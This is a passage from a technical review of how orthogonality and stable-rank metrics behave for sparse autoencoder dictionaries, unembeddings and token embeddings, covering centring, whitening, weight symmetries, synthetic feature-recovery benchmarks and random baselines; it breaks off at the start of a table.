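Some papers measure orthogonality between the rows of X, which represent inputs, and use the result to draw conclusions about the columns. They rely on the identity we used earlier to compute q from a smaller matrix. The squared inner products between rows, including each row with itself, have the same sum as those between columns.

Mavrin, Graves and Chan (2019), in *Efficient decorrelation of features using Gramian in Reinforcement Learning*, penalise overlap between features during training. They use the identity to save computation, since a training batch often has far fewer inputs than the network has features. They credit the idea to Bengio and Bergstra's 2009 work.

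Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, also prove the identity, and cite it to support a score equal to 1 minus the average absolute cosine between the activation vectors of different inputs. The identity does not cover this score, because it applies to squared inner products, includes each vector's inner product with itself, and requires the vectors' original lengths.

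An example with two inputs and two units shows the problem. Let the activation vectors for the two inputs be (1, 1) and (2, −2). They are orthogonal, so the score is a perfect 1. The units' activation patterns are (1, 2) and (1, −2), which have a cosine of −0.6. The squared entries of the two Gram matrices have the same sum, since the inputs give 4 + 64 + 0 = 68 and the units give 25 + 25 + 9 + 9 = 68. However, 18 of the units' 68 comes from off-diagonal entries, compared with none for the inputs.

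Centring breaks the identity if we apply it on only one side. Subtracting each unit's mean from this X changes the two inputs' vectors to (−0.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −1.5). The total for the units falls from 68 to 25, so it no longer matches the raw total for the inputs. To restore the match, we have to compute the inputs' inner products from the centred matrix too.

Claims about decorrelation depend on centring. Mavrin and colleagues call the uncentred product XᵀX a covariance matrix, but it contains covariances only if every unit has mean zero, as Wang and colleagues note in their derivation. The difference is substantial for ReLU units, because two units with an uncentred inner product of zero can never be active on the same input, while uncorrelated units can be active together as often as chance predicts.

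### Whitening and the causal inner product

So far, "orthogonal" has meant that the ordinary dot product is zero, but two vectors can be orthogonal under one inner product and not under another. This raises the question of which inner product to use for a language model's unembedding vectors. The model has one such vector for each token in its vocabulary. It scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with a vector representing the context, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

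*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why a model's output probabilities do not determine the angles between its unembeddings. We can subtract the same vector from every unembedding, because this shifts all the scores for a given context equally and such a shift does not affect the softmax. We can also multiply the unembeddings by any invertible matrix A if we multiply the context vectors by the inverse transpose of A. These changes leave all the probabilities the same, but the cosines between unembeddings can take almost any value.

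Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked which inner product would make cosines meaningful here. They introduced the causal inner product, which is zero for any two concepts that are causally separable, meaning that one can vary freely without the other. A word's language and the sex of the person it refers to are an example. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a version based on Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The inner product of u and v is then

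uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

This is the same as multiplying both vectors by Σ^(−1/2) and taking the ordinary dot product. The multiplication, called whitening, gives the vocabulary's vectors equal variance in every direction. Suppose the unembeddings have variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8, become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. If the vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1) before whitening, they start out orthogonal and end up with a cosine of −0.8.

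Whitening a set of vectors with its own covariance matrix can guarantee a good score, which is then not evidence about the network. If we whiten a centred dictionary this way, all the nonzero eigenvalues of its Gram matrix become equal and the stable rank reaches its maximum of d, whatever the features were. Similarly, whitened activation patterns are exactly uncorrelated whenever there are enough inputs.

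Concept directions are a less extreme case. Park and colleagues compute them by averaging the differences between the unembeddings of paired words, such as male and female forms, and whitening the vocabulary does not force these averages to be orthogonal. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that random, untrained unembeddings have the same geometry after whitening as trained ones, and that sets of random concepts form the same simplex shapes that earlier work reported for categories such as animals.

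Near-zero cosines are weak evidence on their own that a model has learned to separate concepts, because random directions usually produce them too. *When Language Representations Interact* treats near-zero values between language directions as a sign of approximate separability, but that inference needs a comparison with random directions. Larger cosines are more informative because they rarely arise by chance.

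The choice of inner product can still matter. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained SAEs on a model's unembedding vectors. Without whitening, the SAEs learned completely different features, which had no coherent meaning. Whitening can therefore help a method find structure, even though orthogonality after whitening is weak evidence of that structure.

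### Changes that leave the network's function alone

Unembeddings are one example of a general problem. Many sets of weights compute exactly the same function, but an orthogonality score may differ between them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that such a score is a property of the particular weights, not of the function the model computes. Which scores are affected depends on where in the network we measure them.

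In a layer of ReLU units, we can multiply one unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network's output stays the same, but that unit's column of X becomes ten times as long. This could turn a stable rank of 100 into 1.99, as in the earlier example. Column normalisation removes this effect, which is a good reason to use it for these layers.

Normalisation has the opposite effect in the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that a transformer passes from block to block. In many language models, we can rotate this space and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate. Suppose two uncorrelated units have variances of 9 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both have variance 5 and their correlation is 0.8. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are still 9 and 1, so the stable rank without normalisation remains 1.11. With normalisation, it falls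 from 2 to 1.11. Cosines between feature directions do not change under rotation.

Karasan tested how such rotations affect parallel analysis in five language models. Parallel analysis counts how many eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are larger than expected by chance. It estimates chance by shuffling each unit's values, which preserves each unit's variance. A rotation changes those variances but not the eigenvalues of the real data, so it changes the chance estimate. In a control that centred the units without standardising them, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. In the main experiment, which did standardise the units, the typical change was small, about 2 components out of 39.

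The counts were used in deciding whether a text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. In the median comparison, rotation changed 26 percent of these decisions. In a matched control, repeating the analysis with new random shuffles but no rotation changed none of the 1,200 decisions. Two alternative scores that use only quantities rotation preserves changed by less than one ten-millionth, and were about as good for identifying texts with the evidence.

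Attention layers allow even larger changes. An attention head compares tokens through dot products between vectors called queries and keys. If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 10, the dot products stay the same. But the orthogonal keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to a token's position, which rules out some of these changes but not all.

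Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys based on their cosines with other keys. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. The cosines therefore cannot by themselves explain what the attention head computes, although the method may still work well on the networks people train.

| Change with no effect on the output | Scores that stay the same | Scores that can change |
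|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | Cosines and correlations between units | Stable rank without normalisation |
| Rotating the residual stream | Cosines between directions; stable rank of activations without normalisation | Correlations between units; stable rank with normalisation |
| Invertible change to queries and keys | Ordinary rank | Cosines and stable rank |
| Invertible change to unembeddings and contexts | Ordinary rank after centring | Cosines and stable rank |

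One reply is that training produces one specific set of weights, and its geometry is a fact about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs. This seems right, because training may well favour some of the equivalent sets of weights over others, but only repeated runs can show whether it does.

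### What a paper needs to state

Yao and colleagues recommend that papers name the place in the network where they take a representation and check how every step of the analysis behaves under such changes. For the metrics in this report, readers need the following information to interpret a score or reproduce it:

- Whether the vectors are feature directions or activation patterns, and which layer and part of the network they come from.
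- The number of features k, the dimension d and, for activations, the number of inputs n and how they were chosen.
- Whether the comparison is between features or between inputs.
- Which mean was subtracted, if any: the average feature vector or each unit's average over inputs.
- Whether the columns were rescaled to length one, and whether this came before or after centring.
- How many units were dead or rarely active, and whether they were removed.
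- Which inner product was used and, if the vectors were whitened, which data supplied the covariance matrix.
- Whether cosines are signed, absolute or squared, and whether averages leave out the diagonal.
- The score for random vectors or shuffled activations that went through exactly the same steps.
- Which changes to the weights would alter the score without altering the network's output.

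## Experiments in which the true features are known

Because a language model's true features are unknown, researchers also test SAEs on artificial data. They generate activation vectors from feature directions they choose, train an SAE on the vectors alone, and compare its decoder with those directions. They can also use these experiments to check whether an orthogonality metric improves when the SAE finds the right features.

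In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the mean absolute cosine between decoder columns, c_dec, as a way to choose L0. This quantity is the absolute mean Gram correlation of the decoder. L0 is the average number of latents (the SAE's learned features) active per input. Researchers often treat it as a free choice between a sparser description and a more accurate reconstruction.

### Why an SAE with too few active latents mixes features

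The main experiment uses 50 mutually orthogonal features in 100 dimensions. Some features fire more often than others, a random correlation matrix determines which ones tend to fire together, and on average 11 are active at once. The printed firing probabilities add up to 9.9, so one of the numbers is probably slightly wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on this data with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18.

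At 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 18, it still learned many of them, but other latents were mixtures of features. At 5, every latent was a mixture of correlated features, and the latents for the most common features were affected most.

The training objective causes this. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88, so comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would favor the trained SAE over the correct one.

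A two-feature example from their proof shows how mixing features in one latent can reduce error. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. Only f₁ is present on 40 percent of inputs, both are present at strength 1 on another 40 percent, and neither is present on the remaining 20 percent. The SAE may use only one latent per input. If that latent is f₁, the SAE misses f₂ whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. A latent along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ has a squared error of 0.31 when f₁ is alone and 0.08 when both are present, so the average falls to 0.15.

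The same thing happens with any number of orthogonal features. Suppose we tilt one latent by a small amount ε towards a second feature. On inputs where the second feature is present but its own latent was not selected, the error falls in proportion to ε. On all other inputs the error rises only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and an SAE that starts there will move away from it. This happened at an L0 of 1.8 in the five-feature test bed from the first section, where two features are active on average.

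The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. It implies that an SAE should always add a positive amount of the missing feature, but the trained SAEs did so only for positively correlated features. They added a negative amount for negatively correlated features and none for uncorrelated ones. This is probably because the proof leaves out bias terms. A trained SAE adds a constant vector to every reconstruction, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature. Mixing the feature into a latent then helps only if the feature is more or less common than usual when that latent is active.

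Mixing is also hard to undo. An SAE trained with an L0 that rose gradually from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, while one trained with an L0 that fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

### Why the decoder cosine is lowest at the true setting

Latents that each absorb some of the same extra feature become more similar to one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso model this with orthonormal features f₁, f₂, … and another feature g that leaks into the latents. Latent i points along √(1 − γᵢ²)fᵢ + γᵢg, where γᵢ is the weight of the leak, so the cosine between latents i and j is γᵢγⱼ. c_dec is zero when there is no leak and rises to 0.04 when the weight is 0.2 in every latent.

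The experiments support this. Across five random seeds, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was also lowest there for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent. For SAEs with only 25 latents, the minimum was at an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. These narrow SAEs still mixed in some of the features they had no latents for, so the minimum marks the best L0 for a given width but doesn't guarantee that the latents are correct.

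The formal argument covers only mixtures that share a feature. Rotating the true dictionary would also mix features, but c_dec would stay at zero because rotation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. A low c_dec is therefore weaker evidence against mixing than a rise in c_dec is for it.

### The metric on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. These SAEs keep the strongest activations across a batch of inputs so that the average number per input equals a chosen L0. The true features were unknown, so they used sparse probing as an outside check, measuring how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from only a few latents on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks.

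On layer 7 of Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, much as in the artificial data. On layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that, with its minimum somewhere in the flat part. In both models, the elbow just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of about 200, and probing scores peaked there too. On layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Most of the public SAEs surveyed have an L0 below 100, which these results suggest is too low.

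The researchers note that c_dec is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one, because some curves have broad minima. It also doesn't fully agree with probing, especially at high L0. They recommend using it alongside other evaluations and consider it most useful where no labelled probing tasks exist, as with models of biology or chemistry. Their attempt to adjust L0 automatically during training worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

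The probing scores are a reasonable check on roughly where the elbow is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAE evaluations and found a version of this probing benchmark to be the most reliable. Repeating it on the same SAE changed the score by only about 0.2 percent. But when the audit compared four similar SAE designs using probes that read 16 latents, a different design scored highest for each of three training seeds. *Sparse but Wrong* also used 16-latent probes on layer 12, so small differences near the peak of those scores may be noise.

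c_dec should be compared with the mean absolute cosine of random directions, which is about 0.017 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The plotted values for layer 12 run from roughly 0.02 to 0.04. At 0.04 the average squared cosine is at least 0.0016, or 3.7 times the random value, so the low-L0 SAEs clearly have more overlap than random directions. The best SAEs are only slightly above random, and a dictionary of random directions would have a lower c_dec than any of them.

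Good probing scores don't rule out such a dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b while keeping the decoder or encoder at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. If the decoder is fixed at uniformly random directions, c_dec is about 0.017 at every L0. A low c_dec therefore doesn't show that an SAE has learned anything, though it can help choose between ordinarily trained SAEs.

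### When the true features overlap

The main experiment and the formal argument both assume orthogonal features, which superposition rules out. In an appendix, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions to make them overlap. They report that c_dec was still "roughly minimized" at the true L0. This is encouraging, but the test has only 1.25 features per dimension, while the Gemma SAEs have 14 latents per dimension.

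They argue informally that systematic mixing should outweigh the random overlaps of about 1/√d in larger dictionaries. We can check this with the same model of a leaking feature. The table shows c_dec when every latent contains the extra feature with weight γ, first for orthogonal true features and then for random ones in 2,304 dimensions.

| Weight γ | c_dec, orthogonal features | c_dec, random features |
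|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The argument holds only for strong mixing. The leak adds γ² to each cosine, which exceeds 1/√d only when γ is above about 0.14. At a weight of 0.1, c_dec rises by 0.002, which would be easy to miss.

Stable rank would reveal this kind of leak much more clearly. It is about 1,440 for 32,768 random directions at this width, and adding one shared feature to every latent with a weight of 0.1 would bring it below 100, whether the weights were positive or negative. Real mixing probably involves many shared features, which would lower the stable rank less.

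Random overlap adds roughly the same amount to c_dec at every L0, so the minimum can stay at the right L0. Overlap between related features is a bigger problem, because the correct dictionary may then have a higher c_dec than a wrong one. Suppose two true features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. An SAE that learned (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have a c_dec of zero, but its second latent would mix the two features (1.25 times the second minus 0.75 times the first). As described earlier, small networks sometimes give similar directions to features that occur together, so this could happen in practice.

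High overlap also makes features harder to learn. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, where each feature combined its own direction with one that all of them shared. SAEs had little trouble when the shared part was absent, but when it was large, more than 95 percent of the latents in standard SAEs stopped firing at typical sparsity levels.

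An SAE with the correct L0 can still fail to find the true features, even when they overlap only at random. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right L0. They counted a feature as found if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK SAE, which activates exactly 20 latents on every input, found 99.9 percent. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43 percent and the other three designs found 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common features.

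In this experiment, no metric based on the Gram matrix could distinguish a perfectly recovered dictionary from a newly initialised decoder with random columns. The true features are random directions in 100 dimensions, so both would have a mean absolute cosine of 0.080 and practically the same stable rank, q and near-orthogonal fraction.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to test SAEs on larger and more realistic artificial data. The earlier example of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions comes from this benchmark. A few features are common and most are rare. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only when a general one such as "dog" does. On average, 34 features are active. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs trained on language models probably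 also have too few latents to match every true feature.

The benchmark measures overlap by the mean maximum cosine, which is about 0.15 in the standard version. To vary the overlap, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and reduced the width from 1,536 dimensions down to 256. For random directions, this raises the mean maximum cosine from about 0.11 to about 0.25. They also adjusted the amount of training data to the width, so it changed along with the overlap.

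As overlap increased, most SAEs explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more. These SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, so later latents can correct errors left by earlier ones. But with more overlap, their latents matched the true features less well, both in direction and in when they fired. The SAEs were using accidental overlaps to improve the reconstruction, so overlap would have seemed to help them if only reconstruction had been measured.

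No SAE recovered the features fully, even at the standard level of overlap. The best design reached an F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting when features were active, where 1 is perfect. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained the information despite the overlap. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports that design changes found by the AI model Claude raised the SAE score to 0.97. The average cosine between latents and their matching true features rose from 0.78 to 0.84, compared with at most about 0.15 for random latents.

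### Problems with scoring recovery

Even when the true features are known, cosines can mislead about what an SAE has recovered. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) points out that one learned direction can resemble several true features if they are similar to one another. In its experiments, each feature combines its own direction, weighted by √(1 − ρ), with a shared direction, weighted by √ρ. With ρ = 0.7 in a high-dimensional space, the shared direction has a cosine of about 0.84 with every feature, so a single latent in that direction would count as recovering all of them at the 0.8 threshold.

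A latent can also match a feature's direction but not fire when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small network that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. In a poorly trained SAE, all 22 features had a matching latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, but 17 of those latents never fired when the feature was present. A well-trained SAE had two such latents. One cause is that the network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. A latent for one feature in a pair has an absolute cosine near 1 with the other, but an encoder that can't output negative values won't activate the latent for the other feature.

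Shi and colleagues note that in Chanin's tests on artificial data, the L0 that gave the best match in direction differed from the one that gave the best match in firing. Choosing L0 from the decoder alone could therefore miss the best L0 for firing, even with a metric that perfectly identified the best L0 for direction.

### From planted features to real networks

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work on a language model. Failures on planted features can disprove the idea that good reconstruction implies correct features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 more training runs, on data where some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full dictionary,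 and a typical latent's best cosine similarity with a true feature was only 0.5 to 0.7.

The lower-bound argument is weaker as a prediction about a particular model, because artificial data can be harder than real data in some respects. The 3,200 features that Korznikov and colleagues placed in 100 dimensions have a mean maximum cosine of about 0.36. If a large model's features point in random directions, that value would be much lower for them. BatchTopK SAEs learned all 50 orthogonal features in one experiment and almost none of the 3,200 in the other, so the result depends heavily on the data.

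Successes in these experiments are even harder to transfer to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how much they overlap. Random overlap is the only geometry in their benchmark, which leaves out features that need several dimensions, such as the ring of months described earlier. The evidence that c_dec finds the right L0 therefore covers only orthogonal features and a small number of mildly overlapping ones.

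A better test, which would be fairly easy to run, is to compute c_dec for the 35 SAEs that Chanin trained on SynthSAEBench for the audit. They cover five designs at seven values of L0, and Chanin measured how well each one recovered the true features but did not include decoder cosines. The test would show whether c_dec still tracks recovery when thousands of features overlap. Testing related features that point in similar directions would require new artificial data.

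## Measurements on trained networks

When researchers choose the features themselves, they can check whether a better orthogonality score comes with better features. For a trained network, they have only the score and indirect signs of quality, such as reconstruction error or prediction loss. Researchers have measured orthogonality in SAE dictionaries and in the token vectors of language models. Few report the value for random vectors, and including it changes the interpretation of several results.

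### Dictionaries built from real activations

Fel and colleagues designed the archetypal SAE to make dictionaries more consistent across training runs. Each decoder column, which an ordinary SAE can place anywhere in the space, must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors would take too much computation, so they first reduced the data to 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each column move a short distance from its weighted average.

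They trained dictionaries with 2,000 columns on DINOv2, including the RA-SAE dictionary used as an example in earlier sections. For comparison, they included two older methods, semi-NMF and convex NMF, which also rebuild activations from nonnegative amounts of each column. The table's last column comes from a separate test, described below, for which they trained different dictionaries.

| Method | Stable rank | Effective rank | Coherence | Variance explained | Known-object accuracy |
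|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 86.8 | 363 | 0.838 | 83.9% | 0.805 |
| TopK SAE | 141.6 | 372 | 0.728 | 89.5% | 0.814 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 128.0 | 371 | 0.560 | 89.9% | 0.801 |
| Semi-NMF | 5.38 | 186 | 0.999 | 67.4% | 0.830 |
| Convex NMF | 6.65 | 289 | 0.999 | 55.5% | 0.765 |
| RA-SAE | 5.89 | 310 | 0.973 | 89.3% | 0.945 |

The TopK SAE and RA-SAE reconstruct the activations about equally well, but their stable ranks differ by a factor of 24. The reciprocal of the stable rank is the largest share of the columns' total squared length that lies along any single direction. This share is 17 percent for RA-SAE and 0.7 percent for TopK.

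If the columns have the 768 dimensions given for DINOv2, random directions would have a stable rank of about 293, as given earlier, or a share of 0.3 percent. The effective ranks suggest that the width may instead have been 384, as in the smallest DINOv2 model. The three ordinary SAEs have effective ranks of 363 to 372, while random directions would have about 374 in 384 dimensions and about 720 in 768. The random stable rank in 384 dimensions would be about 186. TopK's stable rank is somewhat below random at either width, and RA-SAE's is far below it.

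The participation ratio lies between the stable rank and the effective rank, so we can also bound the average squared Gram correlation q, assuming unit-norm columns. For TopK, q is between 0.0022 and 0.0066. The same kind of calculation gave at least 0.03 for RA-SAE, which is at least four times as large.

TopK and JumpReLU are harder to rank. TopK has the higher stable rank, so its most crowded direction is slightly less crowded than JumpReLU's, but JumpReLU has the lower coherence, so its closest pair of columns is further apart. Their possible ranges for q overlap almost completely. Both have much higher coherence than random directions, whose coherence would be about 0.18 in 768 dimensions or 0.26 in 384.

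It isn't clear why RA-SAE's columns point in similar directions. If many activation vectors share a direction, weighted averages of them will tend to share it too. Fel and colleagues standardised the data first, and if that step subtracted each unit's mean, a constant offset is an unlikely explanation. Semi-NMF doesn't restrict its columns to averages of the data, yet it has the lowest stable rank of all, so the restriction can't be the only cause.

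RA-SAE did achieve its main aim. The average cosine between matched columns from different runs was 0.93, against 0.54 for TopK. Some of this agreement may come from the initial dictionary, which consists of the first cluster centres in the published pseudocode. Two runs that use the same centres would therefore begin with identical columns.

### The test with known objects

Fel and colleagues made 12 sets of artificial images to check whether a dictionary separates concepts. Each image was a collage of four objects, such as different kinds of gems, drawn from a pool of 9 to 20. They passed 2,000 images per set through a vision model and trained dictionaries with as many columns as objects. For each object, they looked for the single latent and threshold that best predicted whether the object was in an image.

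On DINOv2, RA-SAE reached an average accuracy of 0.945, the unrelaxed archetypal SAE 0.948, and TopK 0.814. The gap between TopK and the other two is larger than it looks, because even a latent that never fires scores well above zero. With 20 objects, its accuracy is 0.80, since each object is missing from four images in five. With nine objects, its accuracy is 0.56.

This is good evidence that archetypal SAEs can separate objects, but it provides little evidence about stable rank. The dictionaries in this test had at most 20 columns, and the paper doesn't report their stable ranks. These dictionaries had far fewer columns than dimensions, so their columns could all have been orthogonal, which is impossible for the 2,000-column dictionaries.

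The results for the other methods don't suggest a simple relationship either. Principal component analysis produces exactly orthogonal directions and scored 0.798, slightly below TopK. Convex NMF had nearly the same stable rank as RA-SAE in the large dictionaries but scored 0.765, the lowest in the table. A low stable rank doesn't seem to be enough to produce the archetypal SAEs' advantage.

A third test compared dictionary columns with the directions that an image classifier uses to recognise each class. The researchers took the highest cosine between each class direction and any column, then averaged these values across classes. With 32,000 columns on the ConvNeXt model, the average was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the loosest version of RA-SAE. With 512 columns, TopK scored higher, at 0.17 compared with 0.12 for RA-SAE.

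### Is a high or a low stable rank better?

Among dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well, Fel and colleagues prefer those with a low stable rank. They argue that if a dictionary spreads over fewer effective dimensions, its concepts may have some structure, such as a hierarchy or simpler parts that combine. For example, concepts for a rabbit's ears, face and paws might all share a component for "rabbit".

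Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, mark a high stable rank as good and read it as a sign that the dictionary contains diverse concepts. Thomas Fel co-wrote both papers, so their different readings are more a sign that the metric has no settled interpretation than a dispute between research groups.

The second paper studies models such as CLIP, which places images and captions in the same space. The images and captions tend to occupy separate regions of that space, and many SAE columns respond only to images or only to text. Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a concept shared by images and captions should have the same average squared activation in both. They add a small training penalty that encourages an image and its caption to activate the same latents to a similar degree. The result, which they call an aligned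 SAE, is a variant of the Matching Pursuit SAE from the previous section.

The table gives their results for CLIP at two dictionary sizes, along with values for random directions in CLIP's 512 dimensions. The larger dictionaries also had more active latents per input, 50 instead of 20.

| SAE design | Stable rank, 4,096 columns | Coherence | Stable rank, 32,768 columns | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
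| ReLU | 88.3 | 0.99 | 346 | 0.59 |
| JumpReLU | 231 | 0.50 | 376 | 0.44 |
| TopK | 29.6 | 0.51 | 347 | 0.51 |
| BatchTopK | 161 | 0.55 | 383 | 0.41 |
| Matching Pursuit | 28.3 | 0.99 | 207 | 0.99 |
| Aligned Matching Pursuit | 14.0 | 0.99 | 191 | 0.99 |
| Random directions | 279 | 0.23 | 404 | 0.26 |

In the smaller dictionaries, TopK and JumpReLU have almost the same coherence, but JumpReLU's stable rank is nearly eight times as high. On DINOv2, TopK has a slightly higher stable rank than JumpReLU. A design's stable rank evidently depends on the model and the settings.

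The researchers recommend the aligned SAE, although it has the lowest stable rank at both sizes and the paper marks higher stable rank as better. On CLIP, a score for how much of the agreement between images and captions comes from shared latents rose from 0.33 to 4.23 when they added the penalty. On artificial data that satisfied their assumption, the average cosine between learned and true activation patterns was 0.52 for the aligned SAE and 0.29 for the unaligned version. The two did about equally well when the data violated the assumption.

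In both papers, the favoured design has a very low stable rank on a real model and does well on a separate test with known answers. This is weak evidence against the view that a low stable rank is bad, but it doesn't show that a low stable rank is good, because each new design changed several things at once and neither paper measured stable rank on the dictionaries used in that test.

Neither a lower nor a higher stable rank is better across the whole range. A dictionary with 2,000 copies of one vector has a stable rank of 1, the lowest possible, and a decoder with random columns has a higher stable rank than every trained dictionary in both tables. A useful dictionary presumably lies somewhere in between, but nobody has shown where.

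A low stable rank can come from related concepts that share a component, as Fel and colleagues hope, or from redundancy. Dhimoïla and colleagues note that Matching Pursuit may learn duplicates of its strongest features, and enough duplicates would lower the stable rank. On CLIP, a low stable rank could also come from the separation of images and captions, if most image-only columns point one way and most text-only columns another. Researchers could distinguish these cases by checking what activates the columns with the largest cosines to the most crowded direction. For CLIP, they could also compute the stable rank separately for image-only, text-only and shared columns.

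### When the cosines cannot rank anything

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* describes SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents, trained on activations averaged over each sentence of a model's reasoning. Each latent is meant to correspond to one kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The researchers compared ten dictionary sizes at six layers in each of nine models, so they needed a score to distinguish good sets of categories from bad ones.

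Decoder cosines couldn't distinguish the configurations because they were near 1 in all of them. A cosine near 1 normally means that two directions are nearly parallel, but in the study "orthogonality" means the opposite of similarity, so a score near 1 may mean that the directions were nearly perpendicular.

We would expect the measured directions to be nearly perpendicular, because even random directions are in a high-dimensional space. One of the models has 1,536 dimensions, where random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.02. The largest absolute cosine between any two of 50 random directions would be only about 0.09. An orthogonality score of one minus the average absolute cosine would be 0.98 for either 5 or 50 random directions, leaving almost no room for a better set of categories to score higher.

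Results across random seeds also fit this reading. The researchers trained a 15-latent SAE five times with different seeds and matched its features between runs. On average, 93 percent of features had a partner with a cosine above 0.7. If all 15 directions in each SAE were nearly parallel, two runs would tend to match on all 15 features or none, and the choice of pairing would hardly matter.

If the cosines really were near 1, the likely cause would be a large mean shared by all sentences, and subtracting it before training might have made the metric usable. Under either reading, the score stayed at one end of its scale. Any orthogonality metric could do the same when k is much smaller than d, and computing the random value first would show this.

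Instead of using cosines, the researchers asked a language model to judge how similar in meaning each pair of categories was, and calculated the share of pairs with a similarity below 0.5. They averaged this share with scores for how consistently and how completely the categories described the sentences. The combined score did vary between configurations, and its gains levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories. However, the share of dissimilar pairs measures difference in meaning rather than the angle between directions. It would therefore detect two categories with nearly the same meaning even if their directions were perpendicular, which cosines would miss.

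### A threshold estimated from token embeddings

Researchers can also measure some of a language model's vectors without training an SAE. The embedding matrix, for example, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up these vectors when it starts processing a text. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) used them to estimate how much overlap a model tolerates between unrelated directions.

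The method computes the cosine between every pair of token embeddings and sets the threshold ε at the mean of these cosines plus two standard deviations. Most pairs of tokens are unrelated and have cosines near zero. Related pairs, such as "cat" and "Cat", have higher cosines and form a long right tail. Guha places the threshold roughly where this tail begins and describes it as a heuristic.

The 45 models in the study fall into two groups. Fourteen have an ε above 0.2, and their average cosine is usually between 0.1 and 0.9. The other 31 have an ε of at most 0.1. Nearly all the models in the first group are tied, meaning they use the same matrix to look up tokens and to score possible next tokens. Tying doesn't fully explain the split, since both groups have exceptions.

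One common offset might account for most of the overlap in the first group, and the embeddings might look nearly orthogonal without it. Guha did not subtract the mean embedding, so we can't tell from the results whether the two groups differ in more than this offset.

For the second group, Guha reports that the embeddings stay close to their random starting arrangement and that wider models tend to have a lower ε. The table compares some of the measured values with 2/√d, the ε that random directions would have.

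| Model | Width d | Measured ε | ε for random directions | Ratio |
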